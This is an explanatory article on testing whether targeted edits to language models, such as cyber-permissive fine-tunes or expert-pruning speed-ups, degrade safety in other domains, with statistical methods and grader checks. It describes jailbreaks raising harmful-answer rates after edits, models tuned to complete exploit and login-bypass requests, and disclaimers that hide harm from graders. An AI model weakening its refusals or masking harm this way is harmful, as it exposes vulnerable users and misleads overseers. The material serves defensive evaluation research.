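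| Model | Mental health, simulated | Emotional reliance, simulated | Self-harm, simulated | Self-harm, fixed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.753 | 0.857 | 0.904 | 0.926 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.975 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.961 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.820 | 0.915 | 0.868 | 0.917 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.991 | 0.953 | 0.856 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.985 | 0.976 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
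| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.989 | 0.957 | 0.905 | 0.954 |

All four scores rose through GPT-5.4 and fell with GPT-5.5, as one might expect if these behaviours have something in common. In GPT-5.6 Sol, however, the mental health score recovered completely, while the score for self-harm in simulated conversations was slightly below its GPT-5.5 level. Improving how a model responds to delusions evidently does not always improve how it responds to self-harm, even though OpenAI's October update had targeted both.

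These are different models, each with a great deal of new training, so it is hard to tell from the comparison which training caused which change. The comparison does show that a developer can't substitute one distress score for another. Even within self-harm, Sol's result depends on the kind of test, since it improved on fixed conversations.

The largest regression in GPT-5.6 was in gore, or graphic or gratuitous descriptions of violence. The score fell from 0.800 in GPT-5.5 to 0.708 in Sol, 0.600 in Terra and 0.585 in Luna. These scores would fit a test of 65 prompts, in which case Sol gave six more unsafe responses than GPT-5.5 and Luna gave 14 more. The score for helping with violent crimes hardly changed, so a model can become more willing to describe violence without becoming more willing to help someone commit it.

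To estimate what would happen in ordinary use, OpenAI had Sol write new final responses to past conversations with GPT-5.5. Only two categories changed significantly, and the company did not correct for the number of categories it tested. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and disallowed mental-health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. On the hard test, however, the score for sexual content had improved slightly, from 0.944 to 0.948.

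### Comparing one system card with the next

OpenAI cautions against tracing a category from the October update to the latest model by copying its score from each card, because its policies, graders and datasets change, and it often retests older models using their latest versions. For example, GPT-5.5's self-harm score is 0.959 in its own card but 0.917 in the GPT-5.6 card. Sol scores 0.945, so whether it looks better or worse than GPT-5.5 depends on which card's figure is used.

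The GPT-5.5 card also shows how a grader can create an apparent side effect. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hate, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the lower score came from requests to translate text with disallowed content. Its policies permit such translations. The GPT-5.6 card lists GPT-5.5's score as 1.000.

A comparison within one card avoids some of these problems. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant, it found significant changes only in gore and disallowed sexual content. Sexual content had also changed considerably in the October update. These categories may be more sensitive to general changes in a model's style, or OpenAI may adjust its training for them more often.

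OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is better designed to detect side effects because it also reports how often the model refused legitimate requests. It renames the not_unsafe metric "safe completion rate". GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in every safety evaluation, except for a statistically insignificant decline on hateful images, and it refused fewer harmless requests. General caution therefore can't explain its gains, though it might explain those of the October update.

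The Astra card also covers conversations that reveal an intention to commit self-harm or violence only when read as a whole. OpenAI reports significant gains on these. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for an October update to two other models, lists a separate test, MentalHealthBench, in its contents alongside the simulated conversations.

OpenAI has also tried to limit side effects by giving the model more information instead of only retraining it. It later used safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or harm to others that emerge over time. In internal tests, responses in everyday chats were broadly comparable with and without the summaries, and users had no meaningful preference between them. This comparison does not measure how the model handles other kinds of harm. OpenAI may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

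### Models that refuse less security work

Edits to the cyber models go in the opposite direction. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse legitimate security work less often. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that the model can also examine compiled software for malware and weaknesses without the source code. Because the model is more permissive, OpenAI initially offered it only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

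The edit probably reversed some fairly recent training. OpenAI had begun cyber-specific safety training with GPT-5.2 and expanded it in later models, including GPT-5.4. The announcement gives no results for self-harm, weapons or any other domain that the new fine-tuning might have affected. OpenAI gave the model to government testing institutes in the United States and Britain, but their evaluations were of its cyber capabilities and safeguards.

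OpenAI had a suitable baseline because it had already tested GPT-5.4 Thinking across its usual categories and found significant improvements over GPT-5.2 Thinking on self-harm and non-violent illicit requests. It has also published such results for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for programming, and reported that the model performed on par with or close to GPT-5.2 Thinking in conversation.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) made the size of these cyber edits clearer. The company tested how often models complete advanced security requests, such as building an exploit chain or bypassing a login.

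| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the external safeguards removed | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters around Sol made almost no difference, so the refusals came mainly from the model itself. OpenAI had to change the model's training to get from 2% to 95%. That change is larger than the one Mushtaq and colleagues made with their cyber edits, which also weakened refusals of physically dangerous requests. Their edits involved much smaller models and different training, so we can't use them to predict what happened in GPT-5.6-Cyber, but they are a reason to measure it.

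When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber, it reported results only for security tasks and promised a system card later. The launch announcement for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, links to that model's own system card. The most informative comparison for GPT-5.6-Cyber would be with Sol, the model OpenAI built it from. Running both on the existing category tests and on harmless requests would show whether training a model to do more security work had also changed how it responds to someone planning an attack or thinking about suicide.

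## Designing regression tests for a targeted edit

A *regression test* repeats the same checks after a change to find what the change made worse. One of the most thorough published examples tests a change that was not meant to affect safety. Some language models contain many "expert" subnetworks and use only a few for each token, and companies can speed up such a model by using fewer. In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) gave nine of these models the same 472 harmful requests with and without this speed-up. Under one jailbreak, the share of requests that Qwen1.5-MoE answered harmfully rose from 46.6% to 65.0%. The share also rose significantly in two other models, while general knowledge scores fell by less than two points.

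A test without jailbreaks would have missed the problem, because Qwen1.5-MoE gave no more harmful answers without one than it did before the edit. Its refusals of harmless XSTest prompts fell from 24.0% to 18.8%, which looks like an improvement if the test leaves out harmful prompts.

A developer testing a targeted edit could proceed as follows:

1. Keep a copy of the original model, and fix the prompts, the settings and the version of the grader.
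2. Collect prompts for every domain, including those the edit should leave alone. Add jailbreaks and long conversations, and give each harmful prompt a harmless near-match.
3. Decide how much loss to tolerate in each domain before seeing any results.
4. Run the original model twice to see how much its answers vary when nothing has changed.
5. Run the edited model on the same prompts and count changes in both directions.
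6. Read the answers whose grades changed, and a sample of the others.
7. Confirm the findings on prompts that nobody used while developing the edit.

The near-matches are necessary because a model's caution about harmless requests barely predicts how it handles harmful ones. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured both in 21 open models and found a correlation of −0.03. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in a test of over-refusal but still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. The correlation is across models, so an edit to one model could still shift both rates together.

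### How a level average hides a worse domain

Here is an invented result for six domains with 100 harmful prompts each. The figures are percentages of prompts that the model handled safely.

| Domain | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 96 | 84 | −12 |
| Weapons | 95 | 97 | +2 |
| Cyber | 88 | 93 | +5 |
| Hate | 94 | 96 | +2 |
| Fraud | 90 | 92 | +2 |
| Privacy | 87 | 88 | +1 |
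| **Average** | **91.7** | **91.7** | **0** |

The average hasn't moved, but the model now mishandles four times as many self-harm prompts.

Real updates also mix gains and losses. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 questions 50 times. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average instruction-following score rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of the prompts got reliably worse results. These tests measured ability rather than safety, but an average safety score can also rise while results on some prompts get worse.

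*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends grouping tests by type of risk and blocking an update if any group falls below its own threshold. For safety, the obvious groups are the harm domains, although the form of the request may matter as much. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 81 models on HarmBench, a set of about 400 harmful requests. Several scales of "refusal ability" gave more accurate predictions of which requests a model would handle safely than a single scale did. Seven scales for different subjects had a prediction error of 0.255. The error was almost as low, at 0.258, with three scales for direct requests, requests embedded in longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text. The tests for each domain should therefore include requests in several forms.

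### Whether a fall in refusals is real

Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 weapons requests before an edit and 91 of 100 different ones afterwards. The usual test divides the difference by its standard error, using the average refusal rate $\bar p$ of 0.945:

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/n}} = \frac{0.98 - 0.91}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.945 \times 0.055/100}} \approx 2.2$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would usually count as significant. But testing six domains raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is $1 - 0.95^6$, or about 26%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.05/6, or about 0.0083. The weapons result is not significant at this threshold. The self-harm result in the table, a fall from 96 to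 84, has a p-value of about 0.005 by the same test and is still significant.

The weapons result is weaker than it looks because it rests on only two unrefused requests before the edit and nine after. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of 0.058.

A seven-point loss on weapons that is not significant after the correction could still be real, so the model should be retested on weapons with more prompts before it is released. The extra testing is a small burden compared with a real loss of that size. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and suits a first screen of many behaviours.

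The developer could have worked out in advance how many prompts the test needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the 5% level, each run needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a fall from 98% to 93% takes about 270 prompts per domain, or 410 with the correction for six domains. A fall from 90% to 85% requires about 680, even without the correction. HarmBench has 67 prompts on cybercrime, 56 on chemical and biological harm, and no separate category for self-harm, so it's too small to detect changes of this size in a single domain.

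### Testing the same prompts before and after

If both models receive the same prompts, the developer can examine each prompt's result. *McNemar's test* ignores prompts with the same result both times and asks whether the others changed in one direction more often than chance would explain. In the weapons example, the original model failed to refuse only two prompts, so there are just three ways for its refusals to fall from 98 to 91:

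| Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 |

With eight lost and one gained, the p-value is the chance of a split at least that uneven in nine coin tosses, $2 \times (1 + 9)/2^9 = 0.039$. The same seven-point fall can therefore be fairly strong or fairly weak evidence, depending on how many results changed. None of the three is significant after correction for six domains.

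Pairing usually reduces the number of prompts needed. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{(l - g)^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = l + g - (l - g)^2$$

written here with $l$ as the share of prompts that lose a refusal and $g$ as the share that gain one. The table shows the number of prompts needed to detect a fall from 98% to 93%, rounded to the nearest ten.

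| Design | One domain | Six domains, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts before and after | 270 | 410 |
| Same prompts, 6% lost and 1% gained | 210 | 330 |
| Same prompts, 5% lost and none gained | 150 | 230 |

In 40 comparisons of models on ability tests, Kotawala found that pairing cut the number of prompts needed by a median factor of 2.15. The saving is smaller here because when a model refuses nearly everything, the two sets of results can be only weakly correlated. Kotawala also warns that people who adjust the output of some common sample-size calculators for pairing can end up with half the prompts they need.

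A simpler measure is the *drift statistic* that Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose in *RADE*. It is the probability that two versions of a system produce different types of outcome for the same request:

$$D = \Pr\left[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\right]$$

Here $g$ assigns each request $x$ an outcome, such as an answer or a refusal. If an edit removes eight refusals and adds one across 100 prompts, $D$ is 9%. The statistic flags prompts for someone to inspect, but it doesn't distinguish improvement from damage. It also doesn't count changes within a type of outcome. If a model used to answer a person in distress warmly and now answers curtly, both replies count as answers.

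The drift statistic needs a baseline too. When Potraghloo and colleagues ran an unmodified DeepSeek-V2-Lite twice on the same 472 requests, 36 answers changed grade, a drift of 7.6%. The changes nearly cancelled out, with 17 in one direction and 19 in the other. In Qwen1.5-MoE, by contrast, the speed-up turned 101 safe answers harmful and, judging by the net change, only 14 harmful answers safe.

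Paired comparisons require complete data. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes an automatic system that rejected a good update because a technical error had deleted one of the updated version's results. Each version had given one unsafe answer, but the deletion changed the updated version's rate from 1 in 90 to 1 in 89, so the system recorded a rise.

### Setting a tolerated loss

A test can fail to find a difference simply because it is too small. A developer who wants evidence that an edit is safe should choose the largest acceptable loss in each domain and test whether the data rule out anything worse. With $L$ refusals lost and $G$ gained among $n$ prompts, an approximate upper limit on the true loss is

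$$\frac{L - G}{n} + 1.645\,\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the same quantity as before, with $l = L/n$ and $g = G/n$. The result passes if the limit is below the tolerated loss. Suppose that loss is three percentage points:

| Prompts | Lost | Gained | Net loss | p-value | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.8 | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.9 | Acceptable |
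| 1,000 | 25 | 8 | 1.7 | 0.005 | 2.6 | Acceptable, though the loss is real |

The first result has the highest possible p-value, but it doesn't rule out a loss of more than three points. Even if none of 100 prompts loses a refusal, the true rate of loss could be nearly 3%, since $0.97^{100}$ is about 0.05.

Potraghloo and colleagues used a three-point limit to test a repair for the damage they had found. On 889 new requests, the repaired DeepSeek-V2-Lite gave 2.6 points more harmful answers than the original. That increase is below the limit, but its uncertainty range extended above three points, so the repair failed in this model. It passed in the other two models. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) applied the same limit to another way of speeding up models, and 25 of 27 comparisons passed, with both failures in tests of ability.

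Statistics can't determine how large the tolerated loss should be. Abbas and colleagues argue that developers should set a maximum probability for each kind of failure, and apply it to every affected group of users, rather than trade severe harms against a product's benefits. They also think the company shouldn't set these limits alone, because looser limits make more products look acceptable. The amount of use also matters. If a chatbot received a million messages a week about suicide, each percentage point of loss would mean 10,000 more badly handled messages a week.

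Small losses can also accumulate. If a developer compares each version only with the last and allows a three-point loss each time, the model could lose 15 points over five updates without failing a test. *Alteron*, a testing tool by Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), has this weakness because it replaces its stored baseline whenever a new version passes. Keeping the original results as a second baseline would fix this.

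### Reading answers and checking the grader

Automatic graders recognise refusals much more reliably than harm. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models grade the same answers. Across the 21 models, the over-refusal rates measured by the two graders correlated at 0.99, but the rates of harmful answers they measured correlated at only 0.36. The graders disagreed mostly about answers that gave partial help or came with a disclaimer.

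Comparisons with human reviewers show a smaller gap in the same direction. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), which compared two automatic graders with human reviewers on 185 answers, the graders agreed with the reviewers about refusal on 182 and 183 answers, and about unsafe content on 178 and 177. A grader can also make mostly one kind of error. In a check of 200 answers for *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the grader disagreed with people 14 times, and 13 of those were cases where it missed harm.

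A grader that misses the same share of harmful answers before and after an edit will understate a change in harm but still show its direction. An edit that changes the share missed is a bigger problem. Suppose an edit raises the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 10% but also adds disclaimers that make the harm harder to detect, so the grader goes from missing a fifth of harmful answers to missing half. The measured rate will rise only from 4% to 5%. Fine-tuning can also make answers incoherent, and *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that incoherence makes automatic safety labels unreliable.

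Counting refusals alone would miss much of the harm. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that nine of 18 leading models gave partial answers to biology questions with both legitimate and dangerous uses, which a yes-or-no count can't capture. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a search for refusal phrases and a harm classifier gave conflicting results for 9,653 of 91,090 answers. An answer can be safe without containing a refusal phrase. For example, a model may respond to a request for help bullying someone with advice to treat other people kindly.

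When there are too many answers for people to read, they can review the ones that matter most. For two models, Potraghloo and colleagues had human reviewers label both answers to every prompt whose grade had changed under the jailbreak, without knowing which version wrote which. Counting only clearly harmful answers, the reviewers found an increase of 13.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, compared with the grader's estimate of 18.4. Most of the difference came from partial answers. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the increase in clearly harmful answers was no longer statistically significant.

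The grader must also stay the same between runs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of models that grade essays. A measure of agreement clearly changed in four of five updates, improving in some and worsening in others. The safest approach is to save the original model's answers and grade them again alongside the new ones.

### Easy tests and overused tests

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models all score near its ceiling and are statistically indistinguishable by the criterion in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). Stewart and colleagues found that three of the four refusal datasets in a widely used safety suite were saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%.

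A saturated test can still detect a large loss of safety, but easy prompts may miss a moderate one, because a model can become less likely to refuse and still refuse the most obvious requests. Qwen1.5-MoE's weakened refusals, for example, appeared only under a jailbreak. A good test therefore needs some prompts that the original model handles safely only part of the time. Xu and Wu chose their benchmarks this way, requiring that at least 35% of a sample of questions have a success rate between 10% and 90% in one or more of the models.

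When every update is tested on the same prompts at the 5% level, 20 harmless updates have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A developer who keeps revising an edit until it passes may also end up with one that works on those prompts but few others. The system in *Enmo Safety* scored candidate updates on the same set of about 90 prompts and rejected some because of one or two extra unsafe answers. With differences that small, luck could have determined which updates passed.

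Abbas and colleagues recommend using both a permanent set of prompts and a fresh one, because replacing all the prompts each time would make versions impossible to compare. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) proposes a frozen set that developers rerun after any change to the model, its instructions or its documents. Testers add to the set whenever they find a new way to make the model misbehave. Results from Potraghloo and colleagues show the value of fresh prompts. On 889 requests they had held back, the speed-up raised harmful answers by 5.8 to 21.4 points in the three affected models, close to the original results, so the damage was not limited to the first set.

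### Long conversations

Most of these tests use single requests, but a model may respond well to a first message about suicide and badly to the thirtieth. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a company's tests of more than 20 internal releases, in which multi-turn conversations revealed lost context that ordinary software tests had missed. The tests concerned accuracy and usefulness, not harm.

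Pairing is harder in a conversation because the user's next message depends on the model's last reply. Developers can use fixed conversations or simulated users, and OpenAI has used both. GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm results differed between the two methods, so a careful test would include both.

Replies within a conversation are not independent pieces of evidence. If each conversation has $m$ replies whose grades have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ replies are worth only

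$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 conversations of ten replies and a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 replies are worth about 270. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) shows what happens when a test ignores this. When the researchers split data from an unchanged system and compared the parts turn by turn, they got at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. A corrected test that grouped turns by user brought false alarms under control but could detect only large regressions. Translations and rewordings of one prompt have the same problem, so a test should keep them together when it estimates uncertainty.

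### Which proposals researchers have tried

Few of the recent proposals have had a real test on a language model's safety.

| Proposal | Main idea | What the researchers tried it on |
|---|---|---|
| Abbas and colleagues | Drift statistic and a limit for each kind of failure | Nothing yet |
| Zhou | Frozen test set that grows with each new failure | An illustrative case, an assistant for clinical research software |
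| Chishti and colleagues | Separate thresholds for each type of risk | 25 coding and formatting prompts, by hand, on seven Claude models |
| Hossain and colleagues | Stored baseline and automatic release check | Four versions of a small text classifier |
| Xu and Wu | Repeated sampling of every question | 900 ability questions on three GPT models |
| Potraghloo and colleagues | Paired refusal tests with human checks | 472 harmful requests on nine open models |

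Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition and call for research on how to set them. *Alteron* found 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. In one case, retraining raised a classifier's accuracy from 46% to 73% but made it much more likely to change a correct answer when the text contained extra spaces. Potraghloo and colleagues come closest to what a safety edit needs, but they pooled all harmful requests, tested only single messages and set their three-point limit after running the first two models. None of these studies measured self-harm, weapons and cyber separately after a targeted edit.

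Developers can also test a regression test by introducing a fault on purpose. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) removed safety instructions from a support-ticket application, and the release check detected the change on both datasets. A check is useless if it misses such a change or if it flags a difference between two runs of the original model.

### What to test first, and whether to look inside the model

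Potraghloo and colleagues report that generating and grading 1,416 answers takes minutes on a single graphics processor. For a small model, most of the effort therefore usually goes into writing good prompts and having people read the answers. A developer with little time should run a modest automatic test in every domain and reserve human review for domains where results changed or mistakes would be most serious. Zhou similarly recommends first testing high-consequence behaviour in depth and starting with lighter tests elsewhere.

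Whatever the edit, the domains where the original model refuses least reliably deserve early testing, because their refusals may be the first to fail. So do harmless near-matches in the edited domain, which show whether the model has learned the intended distinction or just become more or less cautious. Forecasts of side effects can help identify other tests to run, but they miss too many large effects to justify skipping a domain.

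Internal measurements can take much less work than grading thousands of answers. Potraghloo and colleagues found that the speed-up moved activations along the refusal direction, away from refusal. In Qwen1.5-MoE, restoring the original position along that direction removed 97% of the increase in harmful answers that arose at the first token, and in OLMoE it removed 71%. A developer who monitored that direction in these models would have had good warning. But in DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which the researchers added later, the first token did not account for the increase, so monitoring only that token could have missed it.

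One internal signal, the toxic persona latent, gave early warning of misalignment in GPT-4o, but the harmfulness signal barely changed when fine-tuning taught a model to accept harmful requests. Internal measurements can help a developer decide where to test more heavily, but a normal reading does not justify skipping the behavioural test.
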